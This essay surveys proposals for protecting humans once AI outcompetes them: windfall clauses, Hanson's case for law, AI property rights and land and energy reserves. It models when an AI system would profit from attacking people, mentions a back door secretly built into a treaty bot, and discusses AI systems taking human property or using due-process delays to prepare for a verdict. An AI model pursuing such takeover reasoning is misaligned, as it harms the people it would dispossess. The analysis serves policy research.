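A company can give a foreign government access to a model in a day and withdraw it just as fast. Chips inside a country's borders are harder to take back, but they take longer to install and eventually need replacing. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which protects its users from being cut off but is a problem if the model proves dangerous.

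People without chips could receive money through a windfall clause, an idea that Oxford researchers published in 2020. An AI company that adopts one promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company pledges 20% of its annual profits above 1% of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion. It would owe nothing until its profits passed $1.2 trillion. If it earned $3.2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for every person on Earth. No company earns anything like that today, so the pledge currently costs nothing to make.

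Such a commitment might be expensive to keep, and the winner would have little reason to honor it after winning, as with a leader's promise to share power. The losers could go to court, but a company or country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the judgment.

Sharing is more dependable when the leading actors do it early. Slower countries could ask for chips, factories and company stock now instead of a share of profits later. Stock protects them less than chips do, because the company's home government could cancel it.

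Rivals could also jointly build a treaty bot, an AI system that enforces their agreement. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi points out that one side could secretly build in a back door that the less skilled side might be unable to find.

### Robin Hanson's case for law

People who can no longer compete might live on what they own, if others respect their ownership. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares this to choosing a foreign country to retire in. You would want low prices and protection from theft and violence, and you would care much less whether the residents shared your values. He thinks people will be like such retirees once robots are vastly more capable. People would have few skills to sell, but could live comfortably as long as the robots kept peace among themselves under the same law that protected people.

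*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that shared values could be worth far more than trade. People benefit from trading with the world economy, but they would benefit much more if its main goal were to please them. This is true, but it helps only if someone knows how to give a machine that goal. Hanson's proposal has the advantage of not requiring AI systems to care about people.

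*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains how law could restrain creatures without sympathy. If a large majority commits to defending anyone who is attacked, even a strong group that robs a weak one faces a stronger opponent. To rob people safely, AI systems would have to organize most of the powerful actors against them without anyone reporting the plan. The robbery would also set a precedent, so each AI system would have to worry about being in the next minority to be robbed.

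Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose private, state and local property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it all over Alaska's objection. They don't, mainly because Americans everywhere would doubt that their own property was safe, and the economy would collapse. By the same reasoning, AI systems that owned property would have a motive to respect human property even after human work had become worthless.

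This protection doesn't work against a single agent stronger than everyone else combined, because that agent doesn't need anyone's trust. It also weakens if there is an obvious line between those who have rights and those who don't, because AI systems could take everything from humans and stop there. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* therefore recommends blurring the line with one set of laws for everyone and as many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations as possible.

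*If Anyone Builds It* expects AI systems to respect one another's property but not that of humans. In its view, powerful actors follow a rule only while they need it. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and humans did not respect the property rights of dodos. AI systems might be able to inspect one another's minds to see who was trustworthy, and could then keep a law among themselves that left people out. The essay also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the important decisions. Nobody can say when the humans there would take over, but it would be surprising if they never did.

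The removal of the Cherokee gives this reply some support. The Cherokee had treaties with the federal government, and many had adopted American ways of farming, but the government forced most of them off their land in the 1830s despite a Supreme Court ruling in their favor. Assadi blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and argues that the removal hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its offers. But white Americans' titles to land stayed secure, so the removal did not cause the collapse of the stronger side's own property system that Assadi expects AI systems to fear.

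Assadi's argument that rights offer protection is strongest for a gradual takeoff, in which many different AI systems join existing companies and markets and come to depend on them. He accepts that rights offer less protection in a fast takeoff. In an essay he last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 5–10%. METR has since reported faster progress at Anthropic, which makes that estimate look low but doesn't show that such an explosion will happen.

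### Rights for AI systems

AI systems may need to benefit from the law in order to follow it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have without being human. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi adds that if AI systems could demand wages, companies would have a stronger commercial reason to align them, because a company would recover its costs only if its systems were willing to pay it back.

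Salib and Goldstein start from a game between people and an AI system with different goals. If both leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack.

If the two sides can trade, each successful exchange gives both of them 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. This makes peace the best choice for each side if it expects the other to keep the peace too. A law giving AI systems rights could help by showing that people intend to trade.

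The result depends on how long trade lasts. If each exchange has a probability *q* of being the last, the expected gain is 3/*q*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that is about a 20% chance of trade ending each year. A system that expected human work to lose its value within two years would do better to attack. The point values are only illustrative, but they show how a rapid takeoff could weaken the incentive for peace. If both sides knew exactly when trade would end, cooperation could break down from the start.

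Salib and Goldstein identify other conditions in which rights would fail. An AI system short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive, whereas one short of chips has reason to hire people for other work, because people don't need chips to live. A system so powerful that it could win a conflict with almost no losses would have no reason to negotiate.

A peace that both sides prefer to war could still leave people with little. In the article's example, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each would expect 40% from fighting and should accept any larger share. If the AI side had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% and people would expect 4%, so both would prefer any division that gave people between 4% and 24% to war. If war destroyed only 1% of resources, the range would shrink to between 5% and 6%. Even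 that share might be plenty in an economy that had grown a hundredfold, but people would have to accept whatever they were offered within that narrow range.

Rights could also help AI systems grow strong enough to stop cooperating. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights, and would not grant AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. One vote per copy would give the most power to the systems that copied themselves fastest, and an AI majority could legally take people's land by setting a tax that people could not pay.

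Other proposals balance human and AI interests differently. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the compute they need to exist. That would be hard to combine with strict limits on self-improvement. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would use due process to balance AI rights against a human right to protection from AI harms. But due process takes time, and a system that thinks much faster than people do could use a long hearing to prepare for the verdict.

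Passing such laws would also take time. Rights matter most for systems that are dangerous but not yet overwhelming, and a rapid takeoff might pass through that stage in months. Legislatures would have to act before they knew whether these systems were coming.

### Land and energy set aside

Property law does little for people who own nothing, and wild animals can't own anything. Governments could reserve land and energy for both groups. In 2022, most countries agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. Cropland covers about another 11% of the land. Reserving both areas would still leave more than half of all land, although much of that is ice, desert or already in use.

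Governments that reserve land for slower actors would also need to limit total energy use, because heat from machines outside a reserve would warm the land inside it. A ceiling at eight times today's level would keep waste heat to about 0.3 watts per square meter, roughly a ninth of the combined effect of all human influences on the climate by 2021. An automated economy that doubled every year would reach that ceiling in three years, and its owners would then have a strong reason to demand a higher one.

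A machine economy would lose much less by sparing the Earth once it could expand into space, since the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's output. But whoever claimed resources in space first could turn a short lead into permanent dominance without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. No country has large industries in space yet, so governments would give up less by accepting such limits now than after one of them had started mining asteroids.
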